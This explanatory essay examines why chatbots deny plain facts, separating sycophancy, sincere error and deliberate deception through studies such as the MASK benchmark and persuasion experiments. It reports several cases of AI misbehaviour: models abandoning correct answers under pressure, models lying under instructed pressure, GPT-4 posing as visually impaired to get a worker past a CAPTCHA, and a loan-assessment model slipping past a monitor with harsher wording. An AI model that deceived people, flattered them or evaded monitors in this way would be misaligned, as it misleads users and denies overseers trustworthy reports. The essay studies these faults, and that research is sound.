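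## How does a sincere denial differ from sycophancy?

It is useful for a chatbot to check its answer when a user objects, but a sycophantic chatbot tells users what they seem to want to hear, which leaves their existing beliefs unchanged. If a user says in 2026 that it is 2024, a sycophantic chatbot will agree. Gemini 3 did the opposite when it stuck to the wrong year after Andrej Karpathy told it the right one.

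Sycophancy is therefore an unlikely explanation for the denials themselves. Abe Gurko wanted ChatGPT to accept that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, and Husk wanted it to find four e's in "seventeen". Wired's question presupposed that the US had invaded Venezuela. In each case, ChatGPT would have been right if it had agreed with the user.

Sycophancy may explain some of the concessions, though. If ChatGPT conceded to Gurko only because training had led it to placate annoyed users with "You're right", it reached the truth by luck, and it is less surprising that the concession didn't last.

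### Comparing two users

A tester can separate the two faults by having users with opposite views ask the same question. Let *p* be a false claim, such as "It is 2024" when the year is 2026. One user mentions that she thinks *p* is true and another that he thinks it is false, and neither gives any evidence. The measure is

P(system says *p* when the user affirms *p*) − P(system says *p* when the user denies *p*)

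Suppose the tester tries this on three chatbots, with 100 fresh conversations for each kind of user. These numbers are invented:

| Chatbot | Says "2024" to users who think it is 2024 | Says "2024" to users who think it is 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0.80 |
| B | 97 | 94 | 0.03 |
| C | 20 | 60 | −0.40 |

Chatbot A agrees with its users, and chatbot C tends to contradict them. Chatbot B says it is 2024 almost regardless of who asks, as we would expect from a system that sincerely denies what year it is.

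Since the first probability can't be more than 1, the difference can't be more than 1 minus the second. If a chatbot contradicts 94 out of 100 users who have the year right, the difference is at most 0.06, so sycophancy can explain very little. The user was right in all the recorded incidents, so we can estimate only the second probability from them, not how the same chatbot would have treated a user who was wrong.

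The tester also needs some conversations in which the user expresses no view. If chatbot A says "2024" in 88 of 100 such conversations, users who think it is 2024 hardly affect its answer, while users who know the year usually correct it. Its tendency to follow users would then mostly be an advantage. Following users is a fault when the chatbot gives their word more weight than it deserves. Even a large difference doesn't establish that, because people usually know what year it is and a sensible listener will believe them. It therefore helps to know how the chatbot responds to other sources.

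### Why chatbots agree with people

Sycophancy arises partly because fine-tuning rewards answers people approve of. If judges prefer answers that agree with a user's false claim, such as that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, slightly too often, the model will become slightly too agreeable. Users seem to share this preference. According to an expert comment from Science Media Centre Spain on a study of sycophancy, people prefer and trust sycophantic systems despite the harm these do to their judgement.

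OpenAI accidentally gave the best-known demonstration of sycophancy in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and praise even foolish plans. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

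Developers now report on sycophancy in the documents they publish with new models, and Sokol and colleagues cite three examples. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Anthropic describes testing its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns of conversation, and using artificial training data to make Claude Opus 4.7 less sycophantic when users push back. These reports show what the companies were aiming for, but they don't establish why a particular model keeps or changes its answer when a user disagrees.

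Approval may only partly explain sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models follow users largely because they follow whatever information enters the conversation. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic could answer correctly, and added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer. The statement came from the user, a neutral third party, or an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work.

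The models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. The user still had some extra influence, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from the neutral third party.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. If the models had been working out what would please the user, the shift would probably have been smaller when the user wouldn't see the answer, so this is evidence that they weren't. It doesn't rule out approval training as the origin of the behaviour, because a habit can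 persist where it no longer serves any purpose.

### How much pressure does it take?

AI models often abandon a correct answer when someone simply disagrees. UN News' *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) describes tests in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by just disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came after disagreement alone.

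Of the correct answers that models abandoned, about eight in ten were lost at the first objection, but this is a much smaller share of all answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that the models got about 90 per cent of straightforward questions right, and that repeated disagreement lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. A model that began with 90 correct answers out of 100 and lost 33 would have lost about 26 at the first objection and kept 57 even after the fabricated evidence.

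In an earlier study at the University of Arizona, repetition had much less effect. Digital Trends reports that the researchers took 100 false statements, some absurd and some obscure, and repeated them up to 50 times in a conversation. They tested seven models that developers have since replaced. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions. Overall it affirmed falsehoods in 12.3 per cent of interactions, compared with less than 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

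One model, DeepSeek-R1, affirmed falsehoods much more often when the researchers argued with it (22.2 per cent of interactions) than under repetition (1 per cent). Its frequent sarcasm made some of these replies hard to classify.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested persuasion more systematically. They gave six small or older models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote up to four persuasive messages for the wrong answer to each question. The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and some versions added politeness, statistics or a claim to authority.

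After each message, the researchers asked the model for a plain "yes" or "no", because it might politely reject an argument and still change its answer. They left that exchange out of the rest of the conversation. Their robustness score was 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one. With the basic messages, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 per cent on general facts but 42.9 per cent on medical questions. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored 4.3 and 1.5 per cent.

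Huang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, because people who reflect on their own views tend to hold them more firmly. Stating their confidence made the models hold their answers less firmly in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

In these experiments the user openly disputes a fact. People also pass on false memories without meaning to argue, and some models readily go along with them. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films. They then had each model judge, without the labels, which statements were true. Finally, a user told the model that the scenes in its own two false statements were his favourites. The same test on 1,000 novels gave similar results.

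In a separate test, the researchers talked with each model about a film and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". If the model didn't confirm that the scene existed, they pressed once more. Only about 12 per cent of the films mention Hitler.

| Model | Correct when judging its own statements about films | Accepted its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference, after up to two prompts |
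|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |

The first column leaves out answers of "I don't know". A model could evidently be good at recognising a falsehood and still agree with it. GPT-5 was the best judge of its own statements, yet it reported a mention of Hitler in more than two thirds of the films. It may have done better with its own false scenes because they often contradict the plot, whereas a passing mention of Hitler does not.

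Sokol and colleagues used the most elaborate pressure, trying to talk 16 models out of saying that the Earth is round, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026.

None of the 20 scripted challenges included evidence against any of these facts. In some, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust him over the anonymous texts it had learned from. In others, he argued that a system that learned everything from data can't know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of argument. The older models often gave in to the appeals to friendship. Some of the newer ones resisted these but gave in to the philosophical arguments.

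Every model eventually endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of five conversations. The experiment therefore shows that all of them can do this, but not how often they do.

In another trial, Sokol and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and then argued with it about the Moon landing. It never said the landing was fake. By the end, it said that it had no justified probability that the landing happened, and that it would say 50 per cent if forced to give a number.

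The supplement describing this trial accompanied an earlier version of the paper, in which GPT-5.2 never gave way in 65 turns without the friendly persona. The researchers concluded that changing the persona could remove the model's resistance. The later version weakens that conclusion, since GPT-5.2 also gave way without the persona after further challenges. A single trial can't show how much the friendliness contributed.

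### What giving way shows

A model that abandons a plain truth may never have believed it, may have changed its mind, or may have changed only what it said. The experiments give some evidence for each possibility.

Sokol and colleagues draw a limited version of the first conclusion. They argue that the models did not treat the five facts as core beliefs, which are close to Wittgenstein's basic certainties. A person who can't answer a sceptic's argument against 2 + 2 = 4 will normally go on believing it and assume the argument has a flaw. The models tended to hold out only until they ran out of replies. But people often give up ordinary beliefs, so this is not evidence that the models had no beliefs.

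Sokol and colleagues did not test people, so it is also uncertain how people would respond to the same treatment. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but nobody concluded from this that the participants had no beliefs about the lines. Some participants said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others said they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out.

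A changed belief should also affect the model's other answers. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships that shrink into the distance without dipping below the horizon, and a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, a good storyteller would say the same things as a flat-Earth believer. A better test would be to ask a practical question, such as how long a direct flight from Sydney to Santiago takes. The distance is more than twice as great on the usual flat-Earth map, so a model that still gives the normal flight time has probably changed only what it says about the Earth's shape.

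There is good evidence that models often change only what they say. In the film experiment, the models generated the false scenes themselves, and they had also correctly marked as false most of the ones they accepted. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their earlier errors when the researchers gave them a fresh chance to reconsider. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also cites studies that often found the correct answer in a model's internal states even as the model gave the wrong one.

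Gemini 3 Pro told Sokol and colleagues that evolution was false after they had made this a condition of their partnership. When they demanded that it say so again, it refused and said that it had been trying to fit in with the framework they had set up. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the other evidence.

In the persuasion experiment, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that the models' answers changed even when a separate question asked only for "yes" or "no". The persuasive messages were still in the conversation, so a model could have been playing along there too. But the models were most vulnerable on medical research, where they presumably had the least knowledge to counter a confident argument. The Arizona researchers likewise found that models accepted more misinformation about obscure subjects. In such cases a model may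 really have changed its mind, though for a bad reason.

Neither giving way under pressure nor holding firm shows whether a model had a belief. ChatGPT's concession to Gurko would be better evidence if ChatGPT had then edited his essay as though Mamdani were mayor.

### Can a chatbot learn to resist too much?

In Sokol and colleagues' supplement, a tester insists that 2 + 2 = 5. Claude Opus 4.6 tells the tester that asking for one small concession after another is how manipulation works, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends the conversation. Both responses are reasonable.

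But Karpathy also insisted on something that conflicted with what the model had learned, and kept pressing after it refused. A model that has learned to treat such users as manipulators might well accuse him of trickery. Google reported when it released Gemini 3 that the model was less sycophantic and better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Both improvements could make a model more suspicious of what users show it.

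To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure how models respond to true corrections as well as false ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two rates. Unsupported yielding is how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects without giving new information. Rational updating is how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that ignored every user would have the best possible rate of unsupported yielding and the worst possible rate of rational updating.

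Many experiments measure only whether a model resists misleading persuasion. When Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on examples of persuasion it had failed to resist, its robustness rose from 60.1 to 98.6 per cent. Their score doesn't show whether the model had learned to recognise bad arguments or to reject all arguments, because it excludes corrections that the model should have accepted.

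*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user suggesting the correct answer but admitting that he wasn't sure. Models that had been through ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 64.8 to 79.6 per cent and still resisted false suggestions well. A model can therefore learn to resist false corrections without rejecting most true ones. This is a mild test, though, because a model has some excuse for ignoring a correction that the user himself doubts.

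Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in current models. They compared how often a model adopted an answer that the user suggested with how often it adopted the same answer from a reliable source. In half the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 per cent of the time and the reliable source 98 per cent. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21 per cent of the time, but it also followed the reliable source only 27 per cent of the time, so its lower rate of following the user is not clearly an improvement.

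The difference between the two models could have many causes, so the researchers also changed one model at a time. Warning a model against deferring to users also made it less likely to follow reliable sources. When the researchers removed a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy from open models, the models kept most of their other abilities but became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Flattering users and learning from them apparently depend on some of the same mechanisms.

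The length of a reply may also matter. *Room to Reconsider* reports that even an objection with no information in it can lead a model to correct itself if the model has room to reason before it answers. Without that room, the model is more likely to be sycophantic. ChatGPT Voice gave Husk short spoken replies, which may have left it little room to reconsider, although it had room to spell the whole word.

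There is thus fairly good evidence that measures against sycophancy can make a model refuse true corrections, but no direct evidence that this caused any of the denials of the year, the mayor or the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Outdated training text and the lack of a search could explain the first answer in most of those cases. Training against sycophancy would at most explain why the chatbot wouldn't back down, and even that doesn't require such training, since Bing's chatbot argued just as stubbornly in February 2023, more than two years before the GPT-4o update made sycophancy a prominent concern.

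Gemini 3 would not accept the year from Karpathy, but it agreed that evolution was false for the sake of a partnership, so it is also a poor example of a model that has simply become too firm. Its distrust of his evidence is not typical either. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, most models were influenced nearly as much by a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned as by the tool itself.

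A developer could find out more by telling a model the correct year before and after training it against sycophancy, and counting how often each version accepts the correction. The developer should also try some wrong years, because a model that accepts every correction hasn't learned what year it is.

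## How does a sincere denial differ from deliberate deception?

People who lose an argument with a chatbot about a plain fact often accuse it of gaslighting. The word appears in the title of the blogger's post about arguing with ChatGPT over Nicolás Maduro, and in the headline about Husk's quarrel over "seventeen". In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband causes the lamps to dim and tells his wife that she is imagining it, until she doubts her sanity. He is deceiving her because he knows that she is right. If he hadn't noticed the lamps dimming, he would be wrong, but he wouldn't be deceiving her.

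The accusation therefore assumes that ChatGPT took Maduro's capture to be a fact and denied it to mislead. The wording of the denial can't show whether it did, because the same sentence can be an honest mistake or a lie.

### What lying and deceiving require

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take their definition of lying from the philosopher James Mahon. A liar states something he believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. They write *B* for what a model believes and *S* for what it states, so a model lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends someone to believe *S*. Inaccuracy is a separate fault, in which *B* itself is false.

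On this definition, a lie can happen to be true. A man who wants to keep a colleague at work tells her that the last train has gone. He thinks it leaves in ten minutes, but it left early. He has lied to her, although what he said was true.

If Gemini 3 took the news behind its answer to be fiction, it may have believed the answer was false when it correctly told jefftk who led the Department of War. Even so, it probably didn't lie, since it seems to have been playing along with what it took to be the user's scenario.

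Deceiving is broader than lying, because people can deceive with true statements or with silence. If a customer asks whether a kettle is safe, a shop's chatbot might truthfully reply that the kettle passed every test in 2024 but leave out that the maker recalled it in 2025. Some philosophers also recognise bald-faced lies, which the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. If ChatGPT Voice was lying when it spelled out four e's and called them three, it was telling a bald-faced lie.

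In ordinary cases, though, both the liar and the deceiver believe the opposite of what they convey. Ren and colleagues accept that a model with no beliefs therefore cannot lie. Theorists who deny that models have beliefs must then describe apparent lies in another way. They can say that a model produces one sentence in most settings and the contrary sentence in settings where somebody wants a falsehood. This describes the behaviour accurately, but it predicts less than an account that attributes beliefs. If a model knows the truth and is hiding it, we should expect it to avoid details that would give the truth away, and to use the truth in tasks where hiding it brings no advantage. Theorists who don't attribute beliefs must record each of these behaviours as a further pattern.

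A sceptic who says that Gemini 3 couldn't have believed it was 2024, because it only predicts text, can't consistently call ChatGPT a liar, since lying also requires beliefs.

### Asking twice

Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, designed the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure lying separately from ignorance. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each contains a proposition with a gap, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was …", and the correct value, here 11.4 per cent. Each also contains a pressure prompt, which uses a situation or instruction to give the model a reason to state something false, and neutral questions about the same proposition.

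The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model the pressure prompt and records its statement.
2. The tester asks about the proposition three times with the pressure removed. If it is a yes-or-no matter, two further questions approach it indirectly.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and works out which value each one asserts. It treats a vague phrase like "some people say" as no clear answer. If the neutral replies disagree with one another, the tester records that the model has no belief on the matter.
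4. A program compares the statement with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the correct value, which gives accuracy.

Suppose that the system instructions say that a chatbot works for a campaign group that refuses to recognise Zohran Mamdani as mayor of New York, and that it should describe Eric Adams as the mayor. In 2026, MASK would classify the possible results like this:

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under the instructions | Honesty | Accuracy |
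|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | Mamdani | Honest | Accurate |
| Mamdani | Adams | Lie | Accurate |
| Adams | Adams | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Mamdani | Declines to say | Evasion, not a lie | Accurate |
| Varies | Adams | No belief, not a lie | No score |

A sincere denial belongs in the third row. It is an honest answer from a badly informed system, and a test based only on the instructed answer could not distinguish it from the lie in the second row.

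*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the MASK benchmark. Some prompts make a well-known fact unwelcome. Others give the model facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. Three more kinds ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. The sixth, "doubling down", tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced. This kind most resembles the stubborn denials, except that the model in MASK first gave the falsehood under pressure.

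Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are out of date.

The difference between honesty and accuracy is more likely to still hold. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher for accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower for honesty (−0.60). The researchers were more cautious about the honesty result in a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, because other ways of measuring honesty gave weaker correlations. They were confident only that honesty did not improve with scale.

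A reader of the post commented that the honesty score is 1 minus the rate of lying, so a model that evades every question scores 100 per cent. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4 per cent score must come from examples in which it evaded the question or showed no consistent belief.

Two checks suggest that the procedure detects something like lying. When people labelled 150 of the examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, the researchers also invited it to step out of its role and asked whether its answers were true. Leaving out evasions, its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. A model's report on itself is weak evidence, but a model that sincerely believed the falsehood would have had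 no reason to take it back.

Simple remedies helped only somewhat. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two old Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Adjusting their internal states toward honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

The benchmark also leaves out prompts that might change what the model believes, such as claims that new evidence has appeared. Where possible, it sets its examples in years that the training text covers, because a model might otherwise "reasonably infer a new reality". This was sensible for measuring lies, but it excludes the situation Karpathy and Gemini 3 were in.

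### How developers report dishonesty

Ren and colleagues complain that developers have often presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations of Claude as testing whether the model provided "accurate and factual information". By that standard, a model becomes more honest whenever it learns more facts, and it is dishonest if it names last year's mayor because it sincerely believes that person is still in office.

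OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, from the same year, described a different kind of episode. The model pretended to be visually impaired to try to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. No measure of factual accuracy would have counted this as a failure of honesty. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covered hallucination and deception under separate headings, and classed a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

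xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted MASK itself. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's 2025 risk framework set a limit of 50 per cent for dishonest answers, which the post calls "comically bad". Within about a week xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that this raised no serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still includes MASK. xAI published the card on 12 August and corrected the MASK results, among others, five days later.

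Separate figures for sincere errors and deliberate deception are useful because the two faults need different remedies. A web search can correct a model that has the wrong name for a city's mayor, but it won't help with one that has the right name and gives another because of its instructions. A company couldn't use a single "honesty" score that mixes the two to decide how often the model should search or whether to change its instructions.

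### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

MASK gives a rate over many examples. Judging whether one particular answer was deceptive is much harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which examines whether a detector of strategic deception can be tested. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples.

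A reflex can look like a strategy. A stick insect fools birds with the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Of these examples, only a poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to think and would act differently if she expected him to think something else.

Smith and colleagues also describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes.

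By this standard the stubborn denials look more like whining than bluffing. ChatGPT Voice kept giving Husk the same answer even though he was very sceptical. A competent liar would have changed the subject, or at least avoided spelling the word aloud. Gemini 3 did adapt to Karpathy's objections by finding a new fault in each piece of evidence, but a speaker who sincerely thought the evidence was forged would do this too.

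In another of their examples, a model learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model came to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, but say that someone would have to investigate.

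Role-play causes a different problem. Researchers who want examples of deception often put a model in a story where a character has reason to deceive, because models have rarely deceived in their usual role of helpful assistant. Smith and colleagues discuss one such example from MASK, in the group where the system instructions supply the facts. They think it is unclear whether a model following such instructions intends to deceive anyone or is only playing a role.

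It seems to me the audience matters more here than the model's attitude. An actor who says on stage that he is the king of Denmark misleads nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund doesn't know that anyone is performing. If the chatbot has been instructed to play an employee who denies that refunds exist, the customer ends up with a false belief, as the writer of the instructions intended.

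The remaining problem that Smith and colleagues raise is the most important for denials of plain facts. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes instead of inducing it to lie. MASK measures belief in one conversation and the statement in another, so it can mistake a change of mind for a lie. Gemini 3, for example, changed its answer to Karpathy about what year it was after it searched. Neither answer had to be a lie, since the model had learned something in between. An instruction can also give a model new information. "Tell customers that the office is closed" is fairly good evidence that the office is closed.

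Smith and colleagues recommend testing the model in closely related situations that differ in one respect at a time, to find which difference changes its answer. They expect several other approaches, such as reading the model's working text or collecting examples from real use, to help but not to remove the difficulty.

### Falsehoods that a model knows to be false

One way to narrow the problem is to set intentions aside. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for what they call knowing falsehoods. A reply contains one if it asserts a statement that the model, given everything earlier in the conversation, believes to be false. The statement may in fact be true, as with the man and the train.

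This definition still mentions belief, so they offer three criteria and treat any one of them as enough to say that a model believes something:

- **Contextual evidence:** the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search.
- **Neutral elicitation:** the model denies it under some pressure or incentive, but very probably affirms it after the smallest change that removes the pressure, provided that no other incentive takes its place.
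- **Training:** the model did well in training on text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing it.

The criterion of contextual evidence is convenient for labelling large numbers of examples, because anyone can apply it by reading the transcript, but it works badly for the incidents discussed here. ChatGPT Voice's own spelling was clear evidence that "seventeen" has four e's, so by this criterion the chatbot believed that there were four and knowingly gave a false answer when it said "three". By the same reasoning, every pupil who writes out a sum correctly and then adds it up wrongly is lying. Karpathy's articles were clear evidence too, but Gemini 3 called them forgeries. Hollinsworth and colleagues do say that they have competent models in mind, but a dispute about a stubborn denial is about whether the system is competent to use the evidence in front of it.

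The criteria can also conflict. Before 2026, a model could hardly have predicted news about Venezuela well without learning that Maduro was president, so the training criterion attributes that belief to ChatGPT in April 2026, when it denied the capture. But by then the blogger had listed the news organisations that reported it, and someone might count the list as contextual evidence that ChatGPT believed the opposite. Neutral elicitation is the most useful of the three in such cases because it tests what the system does with the evidence without assuming that the evidence has convinced it.

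### What training can't guarantee

These criteria would be unnecessary if developers could train a model always to report what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural way of doing this is not guaranteed to work.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. During training, the developers reward correct answers. They can check an answer about rainfall against the report, but nobody measured the sunshine. Sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning they can't observe it and so can't base rewards on it directly. They can only judge from the other measurements whether the sun was probably shining.

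Two systems could do perfectly in this training. One says what it believes about the sunshine. The other works out what the developers would conclude and says that. As long as the developers' conclusions are correct, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

Suppose that on a hot, dry day smoke from a distant fire covers the sky. Both systems can tell this from an odd pattern in the measurements that no developer has noticed. The developers would conclude that the sun was shining. The honest system says that the sun wasn't shining, and the other says that it was, although it knows this is false.

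Friedl and colleagues prove the general result that if a training strategy rewards only behaviour, and doesn't prefer one fully capable system over another, it may produce the system that imitates its evaluators. This holds even if every judgement the evaluators made during training was correct. The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing what affects what in a situation, what a system can observe when it decides, and what it gets rewarded for.

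According to the theorem, such training can't guarantee honesty. This doesn't imply that dishonesty is likely, and the same paper shows that correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give a system an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem also doesn't rule out strategies that use more than behaviour, such as examining a system's internal states.

The paper bears on plain facts less than its title suggests, because evaluators can check what year it is, although they can't directly check what year the system takes it to be. If a chatbot says "2024" in every test they think of, they will know it is wrong, but the tests may not show whether it is mistaken or very consistently dishonest. For an ordinary chatbot that has old training text and hasn't been given the date, a mistake is by far the simpler explanation. The theorem is a reason not to treat passing every test as proof of honesty.

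### Denials that other people put there

A chatbot may also deny a fact because somebody wanted it to. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The General Services Administration and the Office of Management and Budget operate it. Cameron reports in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims* that the site's guidance promises answers from published government sources.

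Those sources often contradicted the president. Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, asked the chatbot about some of Trump's recent claims, and Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* repeats many of its answers. The chatbot said that Trump had not won the 2020 election and gave the certified result, in which Joe Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. It said that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025. It also rejected Trump's claim that he had inherited the worst inflation in the country's history, because the rate was 3.0 per cent when he took office.

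The next day, Dale wrote on social media that the chatbot no longer answered such questions, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* quotes the chatbot's new reply about election fraud, which included "I do not provide political commentary." On Tuesday the chatbot had cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034 under Trump's 2025 budget law, but on Wednesday it said that it didn't provide such estimates.

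According to both headlines, someone reprogrammed the chatbot, which is likely but unproven. Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" it. The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated", without explaining the new answers. Cameron notes that on the first day the chatbot was already avoiding some questions it treated as political. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot continued to contradict the president on other matters, so the change was incomplete.

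America.gov stopped saying that Biden had won, but it did not start denying it. MASK would classify this as an evasion. The reply "I do not provide political commentary" contains no false claim about the election, so the chatbot has not lied about the vote, though a reader may wrongly infer that the certified result is a matter of opinion. If an official ordered the change to keep people from learning the government's own figures, that official was withholding information and perhaps deceiving by omission.

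An operator who went further and had the chatbot state a falsehood would be like an employer who uses a receptionist to mislead visitors. If she knows that the manager is in his office and says that he is out, both of them deceive the visitor. If the employer has told her that he is out, she is sincere and only the employer deceives. With a chatbot, the corresponding cases are these:

| What people did to the system | What it says when nothing favours the falsehood | Who deceives the user |
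|---|---|---|
| Instructed it to state a falsehood | The truth | The operator, and the system as well if it can intend to mislead |
| Gave it forged documents | The falsehood, if it trusts the documents | The operator |
| Trained it until it treated the falsehood as true | The falsehood | The developer |
| Left it with outdated information by oversight | The falsehood | Nobody |

Slocum and colleagues' experiments with invented documents show that the third case is possible. A denial that came from training on such documents would be sincere, but people would still be deceived.

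Denials of politically sensitive events are harder to place in the table. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, users found that it wouldn't discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This is another refusal, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that some prominent models with published parameters lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure.

A model might deny such an event because its training text never mentioned it, in which case the model is not concealing anything it knows. Alternatively, its training text might have covered the event extensively, and the model later learned through fine-tuning to deny it whenever someone brings it up. Like the opossum, this second model may produce the denial as a fixed response to the topic, without any view about what the user will believe.

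This kind of pressure is in the model's parameters, so users can't remove it by editing the system instructions. A tester can try to avoid triggering it by asking, for example, which Chinese leader lost his post in June 1989 and why. If the model answers that the party removed Zhao Ziyang for opposing martial law against the protesters, it has the knowledge missing from its denials. If the model is published, the tester may also be able to question a version from before the fine-tuning.

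### Removing the incentive

The practical test for deception is to remove the incentive or instruction to answer falsely and see whether the system then gives the true answer. This test is not enough on its own, because an instruction can change what a system believes as well as what it says.

Suppose a travel company instructs its chatbot never to admit that a customer's voucher has expired. In 2026 a customer asks about a voucher that expired in June 2025. The chatbot replies that it is still 2024, so the voucher is valid. A tester repeats the conversation many times with the instruction and many times without it. The tester also keeps the instruction but gives the chatbot a task in which a false year would bring no advantage, such as dating an internal record that the customer will never see.

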